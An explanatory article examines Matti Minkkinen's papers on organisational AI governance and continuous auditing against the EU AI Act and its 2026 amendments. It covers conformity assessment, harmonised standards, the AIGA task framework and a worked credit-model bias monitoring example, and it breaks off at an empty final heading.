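# Matti Minkkinen on AI auditing and the EU AI Act

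## What does the AI Act require, and where do Minkkinen's papers meet it?

Matti Minkkinen is an information systems researcher at the University of Turku in Finland who has co-written papers on how organisations govern and audit artificial intelligence. AI governance covers the rules, roles, processes and tools an organisation uses to keep its AI in line with the law, its strategy and its values. AI auditing means systematically checking an AI system, or the organisation using it, against set norms (not using AI to carry out audits). In several of the papers, Minkkinen and his co-authors treat the European Union's AI Act as a source of duties that organisations must turn into routine work, and expect it is likely to create demand for auditing tools. How much demand it creates depends on what the Act requires, of whom and from when, and these details have changed since most of the papers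 came out.

Minkkinen's background is in futures research, the study of how people form and use ideas about the future, and in European debates on privacy protection. The University of Turku lists Minkkinen as a postdoctoral researcher and docent (a Finnish qualification for independent teaching) at Turku School of Economics. The main AI papers came from a project called Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA). According to the University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, Matti Mäntymäki led the project, which had a budget of about €4.25 million and was funded by the state innovation agency Business Finland. Its partners included consultancies and the Finnish Tax Administration. According to the University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing*, the project had two aims, to develop governance practices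 with organisations and to find out how to turn those practices into commercial products and services. In the launch notice, the University of Turku's *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding*, the project's Teemu Birkstedt predicted that EU-wide pressure for transparency "will create a market" for such products. The project therefore assumed that European pressure would produce demand for auditing before the idea appeared in any of the papers. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the law itself.

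### One system's path through the Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places the most extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. Chatbots and systems that generate synthetic media fall into a "limited risk" tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output. Most other systems face hardly any duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) traces these tiers to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Council and Parliament later added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

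A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider has to document that judgement.

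Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the software is high-risk. The company is the "provider", the Act's name for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. An employer who buys the software is a "deployer", meaning someone who uses a system professionally.

The company starts with risk management (Article 9). It must identify foreseeable harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the software marking down older applicants, then estimate the risks, take measures against them and test whether the measures work. It repeats this process throughout the product's life. Risk management is part of a broader quality management system (Article 17), a documented set of policies and procedures with thirteen listed elements, including design control, data management and staff responsibilities. The company must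 also write technical documentation that would let an authority judge compliance, and keep it for ten years. The software must record events automatically, and the company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act also sets requirements for training data, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. If it passes, the company signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.

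After the sale, the company must carry out post-market monitoring (Article 72). It must actively collect and analyse evidence of how the software performs throughout its life, partly from deployers, and use it to evaluate whether the software still complies. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The employer has smaller duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the software operates and keep the logs it controls.

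### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of the ranking software assesses it under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring are consistent with that documentation. No outsider has to review any of this before the software is sold. The same procedure covers every Annex III use except biometrics, though Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require outside assessment for other uses later.

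The alternative is a notified body, an outside organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Within Annex III, its involvement "currently concerns only biometric AI systems", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the digital omnibus. Even a biometrics provider may choose internal control if it has applied official technical standards that cover the requirements. If it has not, a notified body examines its quality management system and technical documentation, can run its own tests, and carries out periodic audits.

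AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess themselves. The omnibus confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when a product contains high-risk AI, if they have applied standards or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt) covering all the AI requirements. It also amended Article 43(3) to include the quality management system in the product assessment and to apply the part of Annex VII that provides for a notified body's periodic audits, neither of which was in the 2024 text of that paragraph.

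A conformity assessment is therefore not the same thing as an audit, although it may include one. Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone who relies on it, that a system or process meets stated criteria, and an audit is one way to provide it. Suppose the employer hires a firm to check the ranking software for bias against the employer's own equality policy. That audit may give the employer assurance, but it doesn't count towards the CE mark. The company's internal control is enough for the CE mark, with no independent auditor involved, but how much assurance the employer draws from it depends on how far the employer trusts the company. Critics of self-assessment start from this dependence on trust. Anyone forecasting that the Act will create demand for *auditing* needs to specify whether they mean conformity assessments, audits or assurance more broadly.

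### What a harmonised standard does

The Act states its requirements in general terms. It calls for "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without giving a number. Technical standards provide the detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this approach to European product safety law rather than to earlier digital laws such as the GDPR.

A harmonised standard begins when the Commission requests one from the European standards bodies. For AI, a joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, does most of the drafting. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but from then on a provider who does so has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden to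 public authorities to disprove compliance. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. It was adopted on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. The law firm CMS, writing about the draft, said it turned Article 17 into controls that organisations can "implement and audit". The Commission's request for this area also covered post-market monitoring processes. Companies that have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, can't simply rely on it, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions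 inconsistent with the Act's requirements.

EN 18286 is useful to the ranking company, but it does not give biometrics providers or product manufacturers the option of self-assessment. That option depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself (risk management, data, logging, oversight, accuracy), whereas EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in a different section of the Act. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the new standard in July. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are written.

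### When the system changes

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with the same deployer. A change made after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An employer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

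Some systems keep learning in use, so a strict reading of the rule could require a new assessment after every update. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. For example, if the ranking software retrains each month on recruiters' decisions, the updates need no new assessment as long as the company wrote down beforehand what the retraining may alter and within what limits performance may move. The exemption stops applying if the software drifts outside those limits and no longer complies, or if the company starts selling it to score staff for promotion.

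Under the Act, the provider must then check whether the software is still within its limits, but no particular method or frequency is prescribed. The provider could use continuous auditing, the near-real-time automated checks that Minkkinen proposed with Joakim Laine and Mäntymäki, though Article 43(4) does not require it. The omnibus did not change Article 43(4).

Under Article 111(2) as amended, systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. The omnibus recitals extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a company that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the unchanged product afterwards. The rule is less clear for learning systems. A recital in the 2024 Act equates a "significant" change with a substantial modification, but an older system never had a first assessment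 in which its provider could have set limits on later changes.

### Where things stand in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties yet binds the ranking company. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, citing the lack of standards and the slow designation of national authorities and assessment bodies. Its proposal tied the start to a Commission decision that support tools were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended text give this schedule:

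| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; AI literacy duty, which the omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
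| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is outside the chapter that the omnibus postponed, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But according to slides on the proposal from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply, so the monitoring duty does not yet cover any system.

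The omnibus also changed the rules for the monitoring plan, on which a provider's monitoring is based. The 2024 Act required the Commission to set a binding template. The Commission must now instead issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. According to the recitals, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation.

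### Which law the papers discuss

Most of Minkkinen's work on the subject predates the final Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024. According to the University of Turku, the continuous auditing paper and *Defining organizational AI governance* date from 2022, and a review of AI governance research dates from 2023. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) proposed the "hourglass model", in which outside demands pass through an organisation into the running of each AI system; their revised version dates from February 2023. Any discussion of the Act's articles in these papers therefore concerns the 2021 proposal. Only the 2025 publications, on generative AI, clearly came after the final text.

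Much of the proposal that is relevant to Minkkinen's papers survived in the final Act, including internal control for most Annex III systems, the provider's duty to monitor (moved from Article 61 to Article 72) and the exemption for planned learning. The Act gives organisations that use AI more duties than the proposal did, and calls them "deployers" instead of "users". Public bodies and some private firms must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. These changes make the Act more relevant to research on how organisations govern the AI they use, and not just the AI they build. However, a new exemption in Article 6(3) reduces that relevance by taking some systems out of the high-risk class.

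The change to the monitoring plan may matter most for the auditing papers. In 2022 a toolmaker could expect a single binding EU template and build software to fill it in. Now each provider may design its own plan, so there is more room for different tools but no required common format.

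## How does the Act shape governance inside an organisation?

The Act requires a provider to produce things such as a risk management process and a monitoring plan, but mostly lets the provider decide who does the work and how it fits with existing management. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Defining organizational AI governance*, treat this as a field of its own. Their definition covers the ethical principles the organisation follows as well as the law, strategy and values, whereas an earlier definition for businesses covered only strategy and objectives. They place AI governance inside corporate and IT governance, partly overlapping with data governance, and argue that it should build on those areas without duplicating their processes.

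### The hourglass model

In the hourglass paper, Mäntymäki and colleagues divide AI governance into three layers. The top, "environmental" layer contains outside demands that the organisation can't directly control. They rank these roughly by how binding they are: law, then ethics guidelines, then pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. They found no studies of public awareness of AI governance, so stakeholder pressure has the least evidence. In the organisational layer, managers decide what they want from AI, which values the organisation holds and how much legal, reputational and other risk it will tolerate. In the AI-system layer, it is mainly designers and developers who apply those decisions to each system.

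Demands flow down through the organisation like sand through an hourglass. A law or principle doesn't make AI responsible until someone translates it into a process, for example by turning "fairness" into a test that developers run before release. Information also flows back up, because managers need an overview of all their AI systems. The organisation can also try to influence lawmakers and stakeholders.

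Another arrow goes directly from the top layer to the AI system, because many legal requirements, such as documentation, concern the system itself. Much of the AI Act's effect comes through this direct route. Its rules on data, logging and accuracy apply to every high-risk system, whatever the provider's strategy or values, so managers can decide only how to meet them.

Minkkinen and his co-authors gave two reasons for building on EU law. The EU had been developing AI policy since 2018 and, in their view, had got further than US legislation or China's state-led system. They also thought other regions might adopt compatible rules, in which case organisations that followed EU law would be well placed elsewhere. They then checked each element of their framework against the relevant sections of the 2021 proposal, but did not publish the results, so readers can't see which article each element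 corresponds to.

### The 67 tasks

The AIGA framework, an appendix to the paper, divides the AI-system layer into 67 tasks in eight groups: the AI system (16 tasks), algorithms (14), data (9), risks and impacts (9), transparency, explainability and contestability (5), accountability (3), development and operations (3), and compliance (8). The accountability tasks create three roles. A Head of AI oversees all the organisation's AI, an AI System Owner answers for each system, and an Algorithm Owner answers for each algorithm.

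Most of the other groups follow the same pattern over a system's life. The organisation decides what it wants from the system, tests for that before release, then monitors the system with metrics and alarm thresholds. It also holds regular "health checks", broader reviews of whether the system, its users or its surroundings have changed.

The compliance tasks, T60 to T67, follow the same pattern. At the start of a project, the organisation identifies the laws that may affect the system and tells everyone working on it about them (T60). Once the intended use and users are roughly clear, its lawyers analyse the legal risks of different designs in depth (T61), and developers consult the lawyers before making decisions that affect those risks (T62). One reason given is that a company that builds a non-compliant feature may lose its investment.

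Before release, the organisation plans how it will monitor changes in the law and in the system (T63) and how it will regularly review compliance (T64). The lawyers then carry out and document a compliance assessment before anyone approves the system or deploys a "materially new version" (T65). This is the only task that the System Owner "must", rather than "should", ensure happens. After release, the organisation monitors as planned and corrects any breach (T66), and regularly reviews compliance (T67).

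### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank builds and uses its own model to score people who apply for loans. Credit scoring of individuals is an Annex III use, so the model is high-risk. The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply, because it never covers systems that profile people. The bank is both provider and deployer. The tasks below are matched to duties in the final Act independently of the Turku group.

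| What the bank does | Task | Closest duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out which rules apply and classifies the model | T60–T61 | Article 6 and Annex III |
| Keeps documents on the model in a central register | T1 | Articles 11 and 18 |
| Defines the intended use and foreseeable misuse | T3, T19 | Article 9 |
| Checks the source and quality of the data | T31–T34 | Article 10 |
| Assesses and reduces harm to applicants | T40–T44 | Articles 9 and 27 |
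| Sets performance targets and tests the model against them | T7, T12, T21, T26 | Articles 9 and 15 |
| Plans how to explain scores to applicants | T49–T50 | Articles 26(11) and 86 |
| Assesses compliance, then approves the model | T65, T13 | Article 43 |
| Controls new versions | T9, T14 | Article 43(4) |
| Monitors performance, impact and compliance | T15, T47, T66 | Articles 26(5) and 72 |
| Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs | **No task** | Articles 12 and 19 |
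| Makes sure staff can override or stop the model | **No task** | Article 14 |
| Protects the model against cyberattacks | **No task** | Article 15 |
| Signs the declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the model | **No task** | Articles 47–49 |
| Reports serious incidents to the authorities | **No task** | Article 73 |

The match is closest on data. T34 calls for data that is "sufficiently relevant, complete, and representative", which is close to the wording of Article 10 in the 2021 proposal. The framework also included a review of the system's effects on people's fundamental rights (T42) before the law required one. That duty appeared only in the final Act, where Article 27 applies it to banks that use AI for credit scoring. However, T42 applies only if an earlier screening finds a non-negligible impact, and it doesn't include notifying the authority of the result, which Article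 27 requires.

Under T43, the bank should make sure that the model's outputs comply with non-discrimination law. To test for ethnic bias, the bank may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose, under strict safeguards. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended the permission to deployers, so a bank that buys its model can also use such data to test for bias in exceptional cases.

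Several of the missing tasks concern dealings with authorities. Under T66 the bank would correct a breach, but no task requires it to report one. The gaps on logging and human oversight are harder to explain, because the 2021 proposal already had an article on each. The authors compared each element of the framework with the Act. This would reveal elements that conflict with the law but not legal duties that the framework lacks, which may explain the gaps.

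T65 is also looser than a conformity assessment, because the lawyers decide what to examine, whereas Annex VI lists what internal control must cover. A bank could complete T65 with a short memo from its lawyers and still have no valid conformity assessment.

Under Article 17(4), a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having most of the required quality management system. It must still set up risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting under the Act. This provision supports the 2022 argument for building AI governance onto existing structures, and it fits well with T59, which integrates AI governance with an organisation's other governance processes.

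### Whose risk tolerance?

Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework "value-agnostic", meaning it favours no particular ethical stance, although they also designed it to help produce transparent, accountable, fair and non-maleficent AI. Most checks use the organisation's own standards, and some 40 of the 67 tasks refer to its values or risk tolerance. Even in T67, the regular compliance review, the stated test is whether compliance processes fit the organisation's "values and risk tolerance", not whether the system meets the law.

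Suppose the bank's model rejects creditworthy applicants with short credit histories unusually often. A bank that cares mainly about losses from bad loans could find this well within its risk tolerance, since turning away good customers costs it little. But Article 9 is about harm to the people affected, and the bank can't ignore that harm just because its own exposure is small.

The contrast has limits, though. The hourglass paper assumes that organisations use AI within the law, and T43 and T65 involve legal checks whatever the organisation's values. The Act also leaves the provider to judge whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable. Both the framework and the Act therefore rely on the organisation's judgement, but the Act determines whose interests count. A bank could close most of the gap between the two by writing the Act's requirements into its risk tolerance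 as limits that managers can't trade off against other goals.

There is little evidence on how the framework performs in use. The authors developed it with companies that use AI or sell advice on it, which probably made it more practical, but loan applicants and regulators had no obvious say in it. They also tested it with a large Finnish financial company, but the paper doesn't describe the test or report what the company changed afterwards.

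In 2025 an outside group, Burns, Edelberg and colleagues, examined the framework in *AI Governance*. They wanted a way for DYNAMO, an EU-funded cybersecurity project, to comply with the Act. DYNAMO is developing AI tools for threat intelligence and business continuity in healthcare, energy and marine transport. The researchers had planned to design their own governance structure, but chose the AIGA framework after looking at the alternatives. They concluded that its task list gives "excellent guidance" on development and workflows, but only at a general level. The project would have to do most of its governance "on the fly", because each algorithm would need its own assessment and some of the algorithms did not exist yet.

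This was desk research, based largely on the Turku group's own publications, and the researchers left practical testing for later. It shows that outsiders found the list usable as a plan, but not that following it leads to compliance. Burns and colleagues also class DYNAMO as high-risk because it will work in critical sectors. But the Act classifies systems by use, and according to a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The omnibus has since narrowed "safety component" further, to systems whose intended purpose includes preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property. Some of DYNAMO's tools may therefore not be high-risk, and T60 and T61 should settle this before a project plans its compliance work.

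### Minkkinen's later joint papers

Minkkinen and the Turku group have more recently studied why organisations govern AI and what guidance they have. In *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use*, Pervez, Minkkinen and colleagues (2025) ask what leads professionals to use generative AI at work. They draw on institutional theory, which distinguishes coercive pressure (such as laws), normative pressure (such as professional standards) and mimetic pressure (copying others). They propose that all three affect how people use generative AI, and that governance practices such as ethical safeguards and usage monitoring mediate this effect.

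The paper offers a conceptual framework without data, and its central idea, that governance is a mediator, could mean two things. In the usual sense of the term, the law leads a company to adopt rules, and those rules change what staff do. But Pervez and colleagues also expect governance to strengthen or weaken the effect of outside pressure, which statisticians call moderation. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot policy has any effect would need different data to test each version. Such tests are feasible, as shown by *Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024), which used a survey of 272 respondents and 38 interviews in Canadian public administration to study how institutional pressure affects the benefits people see in AI.

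*Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared academic research with "grey literature", meaning guidance from bodies such as consultancies, standards organisations and AI companies. *Defining organizational AI governance* had called for such a synthesis four years earlier. A search of leading information systems journals and two conferences for January 2022 to March 2025 returned 1,501 studies. Of these, 38 met the criteria, and following up references added ten more. For the grey literature, experts helped list 26 organisations. Their websites yielded 292 documents, of which 27 passed a quality check.

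Khan and colleagues found three differences in emphasis between academic papers and practitioner documents. Academic papers tend to start from principles such as privacy and accountability, while practitioner documents start from policies and often leave the principles unstated. Academics describe mechanisms, such as methods for detecting bias, while practitioners describe how to fit controls into daily operations. Academic papers also concentrate on preparing data, testing and approval before release, and practitioner guidance on monitoring and maintenance afterwards. They conclude that organisations need both approaches. This seems right for the Act at least, since Articles 9 and 10 require work before release and Article 72 requires work afterwards.

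The choice of sources may have produced part of the contrast. The authors searched for academic work in information systems outlets but not in fields such as computer science, where researchers also study how to monitor models in use. They also excluded grey literature with a purely legal or technical focus, which probably included some of the most detailed guidance on complying with the Act. They suggest that many organisations may be governing only one half of a system's life, but publications are weak evidence of what organisations do.

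### What organisations are doing about the Act

Soto-Acosta, Popa and Ros-Galvez, in *How AI integrators translate AI regulation into innovation* (2026), studied seven AI integrators, firms that turn AI technology into solutions for clients. They used institutional theory, as Pervez and colleagues did, but collected data from firms. The firms saw the Act as both a constraint and a help. Legal and professional pressure led them to do more than compliance required, and uncertainty about the rules led them to comply early and keep their governance flexible. How well a firm coped with the uncertainty depended on how mature its governance already was. Governance maturity therefore acted more like a moderator than a mediator, although for firms and not individual staff. The optimistic findings may not generalise, because the study covered only seven firms and all of them can present compliance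 to clients as a selling point.

Public bodies seem to find it harder. Hietala, Ciriello and colleagues (2025), in *From Dialectics to Multilectics*, studied a Finnish hospital, a government agency and a municipality. They found that the conflict between compliance and innovation was connected to unclear law, contradictions between institutions and ethical dilemmas. These tensions formed a network and could not be settled one pair at a time. This complicates the hourglass, in which Mäntymäki and colleagues picture translation as a flow from the top layer to the bottom, though they acknowledge that outside demands can be vague or contradictory. If the hospital's lawyers can't tell whether it is a provider or a deployer, the developers won't get a clear answer from T61.

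An organisation can also respond to the Act by not building a system. In an earlier study of 14 Nordic public bodies, Hietala found responses ranging from suppressing innovation to combining it with compliance. Kuntaliitto, the association of Finnish municipalities, reports that some of its members avoid high-risk systems, and projects in the "grey area" around them, because they expect so much administrative work. Kuntaliitto represents bodies that would benefit from lighter rules, so it has a reason to stress the burden. But if the report is right, studies of how organisations govern their AI will miss some of the Act's effect, because they can't cover systems that were never built.

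The Act has already changed some organisations' governance on paper. The Finnish State Treasury has published its own governance model in *Tekoälyn hallinta* (Hotti and Mäki, 2025), which analyses what the Act's risk classes and roles mean for developing and deploying AI. There is less evidence that routines have changed. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry professionals, found that it was often unclear who was responsible for AI governance, which is the problem the framework's three accountability roles address. It also found that many companies dealt with risks only after something had gone wrong, and relied on suppliers' compliance claims that were often unverified.

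*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey with only 15 responses. Respondents rated the Act as highly important, but 47% spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and the GDPR. Checklists, tables and wikis were among the most common ways of handling compliance, and few organisations had policies that they had fully implemented and continuously monitored. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so organisations that are slow to prepare are not yet failing to comply with them.

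## Why would the Act call for continuous auditing, and can existing tools provide it?

In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) suggested that software that audits AI systems more or less all the time could help providers meet the Act's duty of post-market monitoring, which was then a proposal. Their argument rests only partly on the Act.

### From snapshots to the Act

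Auditors have traditionally checked a system, reported, and come back months later. Minkkinen and colleagues call such an audit a snapshot. They acknowledge that many AI systems use fairly static models, but others keep adapting, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and may behave unpredictably. Such a system can pass an audit in January and break the same rules in March. It may also change faster than people can organise another audit.

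The 2021 proposal for the Act required monitoring but left the method largely open. Minkkinen and colleagues reasoned that continuous auditing tools could provide a concrete way to meet this duty, and that the Act "may thus increase the demand" for them. They also saw uses beyond legal compliance, such as checking lower-risk systems against a company's own ethical commitments.

Of these points, only the monitoring duty is law. The point about snapshots concerns audit practice, the point about adaptation concerns technology, and the demand for tools is a forecast. The point about adaptation is, if anything, too narrow, because static systems need monitoring too. In its discussion of AI that inspects medical devices, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that a model that never retrains can still get worse when its inputs or surroundings change.

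Minkkinen and colleagues wrote that the EU had already noted the potential of continuous auditing, but the provisions they cite are about monitoring, so the legal point is weaker than it looks. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) wrote in *capAI*, a procedure for assessing systems against the proposed Act, that an auditor must be operationally independent of whoever is being audited. Article 72 has no such condition, so the engineers who built a system can also monitor it.

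The Act also doesn't say how often providers must check. Article 72(2) requires them to evaluate "continuous compliance". Here "continuous" describes the compliance, so the system must meet the requirements at all times, but the provider may check at intervals. *ARC-2* (2026), a monitoring design for autonomous robots, nonetheless treats the phrase as legal backing for its approach. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, goes further and argues that static audits can't satisfy Article 9, which calls risk management a "continuous iterative process". But the same sentence of the Act requires "regular systematic review and updating", which a provider could do every quarter.

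*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that providers can generally meet the duties to update risk assessments and technical documentation with periodic reports, which it considers a weakness of the law. The required contents of the monitoring plan are less clear, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) found little beyond the plan's scope and some general recommendations. Continuous auditing is therefore one lawful way to do the monitoring, but the Act does not require it.

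The best legal reason to use continuous auditing is the exemption for planned learning, which holds only within the documented limits. A provider that retrains its model every night but checks it against those limits once a year could unknowingly sell an unassessed system for months. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that evidence from monitoring may help to show that a substantial modification has occurred.

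### What the definition covers

Continuous auditing comes from accounting. Groomer and Murthy introduced it in 1989 to give auditors information in near real time, and Vasarhelyi and Halper added a monitoring layer in 1991. Such a system might compare each invoice with its purchase order and send the auditor only the exceptions. Minkkinen and colleagues applied the idea to AI, defining continuous auditing of AI (CAAI) as a near-real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against "relevant norms and standards".

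The norms and standards in the definition go beyond technical standards such as EN 18286 to include norms from law, ethics and society, which Minkkinen and colleagues expect to change over time. They adapted the wording from an earlier definition of ethics-based auditing but left out its mention of principles, because software can't check a principle until somebody has turned it into a norm or standard. The definition is therefore broad, but how much a given tool covers depends on that earlier human work. Accounting tools can check whether an invoice matches its purchase order, but fairness has no such ready-made test, and Minkkinen and colleagues accept that auditors can't simply reuse those tools for AI.

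Minkkinen and his coauthors expect internal auditors to adopt continuous auditing of AI (CAAI) first, because it needs constant access to the AI system. External auditors might follow as the market for AI audits develops.

### A credit model that drifts

Suppose the bank from the previous section has its credit model audited every 1 January. (The numbers here are invented.) The auditors find that the model approves 50% of applicants in group A and 43% in group B. The ratio of B's rate to A's, which *capAI* lists as "disparate impact", is 0.86. On 1 April the model retrains on new data and begins to approve only 37% of group B, with no change for group A, so the ratio drops to 0.74.

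The bank also runs an automatic check every day, with an alarm if the ratio falls below 0.80. If 300 people from each group apply daily, a ratio based on one day's decisions would set off the alarm by chance about one day in five, even at the old approval rates. So each day the bank calculates the ratio over the previous 30 days. This makes false alarms very rare, but the check reacts more slowly because older decisions still count. The alarm goes off on about the sixteenth day, by which time the model has refused some 290 people in group B whom it would have approved at the old rate. The next annual audit comes after 275 days and almost 5,000 such refusals.

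The 0.80 threshold is a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. It isn't in the Act, and the bank would have to justify using it for credit. If the bank compares ethnic groups, it would also be using sensitive data every day under a permission meant for exceptional cases.

The check also can't show whether the ratio is the right measure. Suppose a recession has hit group B harder, and the model now approves exactly those applicants who would repay: 50% of A and 37% of B. Creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a loan, which satisfies another definition of fairness, equal opportunity, but the alarm still goes off. Floridi and colleagues warn that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive. The bank couldn't easily check equal opportunity daily instead, because it learns who repays only months or years later, and never learns whether the people it refused would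 have repaid. Continuous auditing therefore favours measures that are available immediately, even if they aren't the best.

### The survey of tools

To see what was already available, Minkkinen and colleagues ran targeted searches for publications that offered an AI auditing tool or framework. They gave each one point for every criterion it met:

- it works in real time or nearly so
- it repeats regularly
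- it collects and evaluates data
- it runs automatically
- it uses predetermined criteria
- it serves to fulfil legal requirements

They rated a score of 5 or 6 as high suitability for CAAI, 3 or 4 as medium, and 0 to 2 as low or uncertain. They concluded that few frameworks were directly suitable. However, the totals in their text don't match the rows of their results table:

| | Total in the text | Rows in the table | Rows without three late entries |
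|---|---|---|---|
| High (5–6) | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Medium (3–4) | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Low or uncertain (0–2) | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| **All works** | **35** | **38** | **35** |
| Frameworks | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Tools | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The three late entries, which come last in the paper's list of works, are capAI, the Z-Inspection process for assessing trustworthy AI, and a framework for accountable algorithms by Cobbe and colleagues. Without them every total matches the text, so the authors probably added them during revision and forgot to update the counts. The dates fit this explanation, since capAI appeared on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, the day after the journal received the manuscript on 24 March 2022. The table also gives the World Economic Forum's framework for facial recognition a 3, although it meets four criteria. Either score puts it in the medium group, and none of these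 errors changes the overall conclusion.

Giving every criterion one point is a bigger problem, because Minkkinen and colleagues regard real-time operation, repetition and automation as essential to continuous auditing and note that the other criteria also apply to ordinary audits. Z-Inspection reaches the medium group without meeting any of the essential three. Eight of the 38 works meet all three, and eight have high scores, but they are not the same eight. An audit system for cloud data and a risk management framework scored 5 although they do not repeat regularly. Two tools for fairness and related problems met all three essential criteria but scored only 4.

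The three works that scored 6 out of 6 are capAI and two guidance documents, one from Singapore's data protection authority and one from the UK's, so a high score doesn't mean that a work is software.

### Why capAI got full marks

Floridi and colleagues designed capAI mainly for providers who assess their own systems under internal control. It produces an internal review protocol, a datasheet for the EU database and an optional public scorecard. The protocol is a checklist of 40 items, each assigned to a senior manager, product owner, project manager or data scientist.

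Seven items on the checklist cover the system's operation. The product owner describes the risks of drift and outlines a strategy for monitoring them, with critical thresholds as one suggested element. A senior manager schedules periodic reviews. At the bank, the checklist might prompt somebody to write down the 0.80 threshold, but it would not calculate the ratio or raise the alarm.

Minkkinen and colleagues don't explain why they gave capAI points for real-time operation and automation, but they seem to have scored it on what it recommends. *capAI* recommends that auditors monitor a system's outputs continuously, and states that audits of adaptive systems need at least some real-time monitoring. But it also states that its approach doesn't break with "the periodic nature of traditional audits", and it lists "continuous" among criteria that it calls aspirational. *Conformity assessment procedures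 under the AI Act* (2026) describes capAI as a framework for organisational governance, which is closer to what it does.

Minkkinen and colleagues based their scores on publications, and explain that the low-scoring ones neither mentioned nor specified the criteria. The scores therefore reflect only what the tools' developers wrote about. To find out whether a tool can audit continuously, a tester would have to connect it to a working system, introduce a known fault such as the drop in group B's approvals, and measure how long the tool takes to raise an alarm.

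In a larger study two years later, Birhane, Raji and their co-authors (2024) mapped 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but these often did too little to support accountability, which was the purpose of the audits. The bank's alarm also does too little for accountability if nobody has to act on it.

### Tools since 2025

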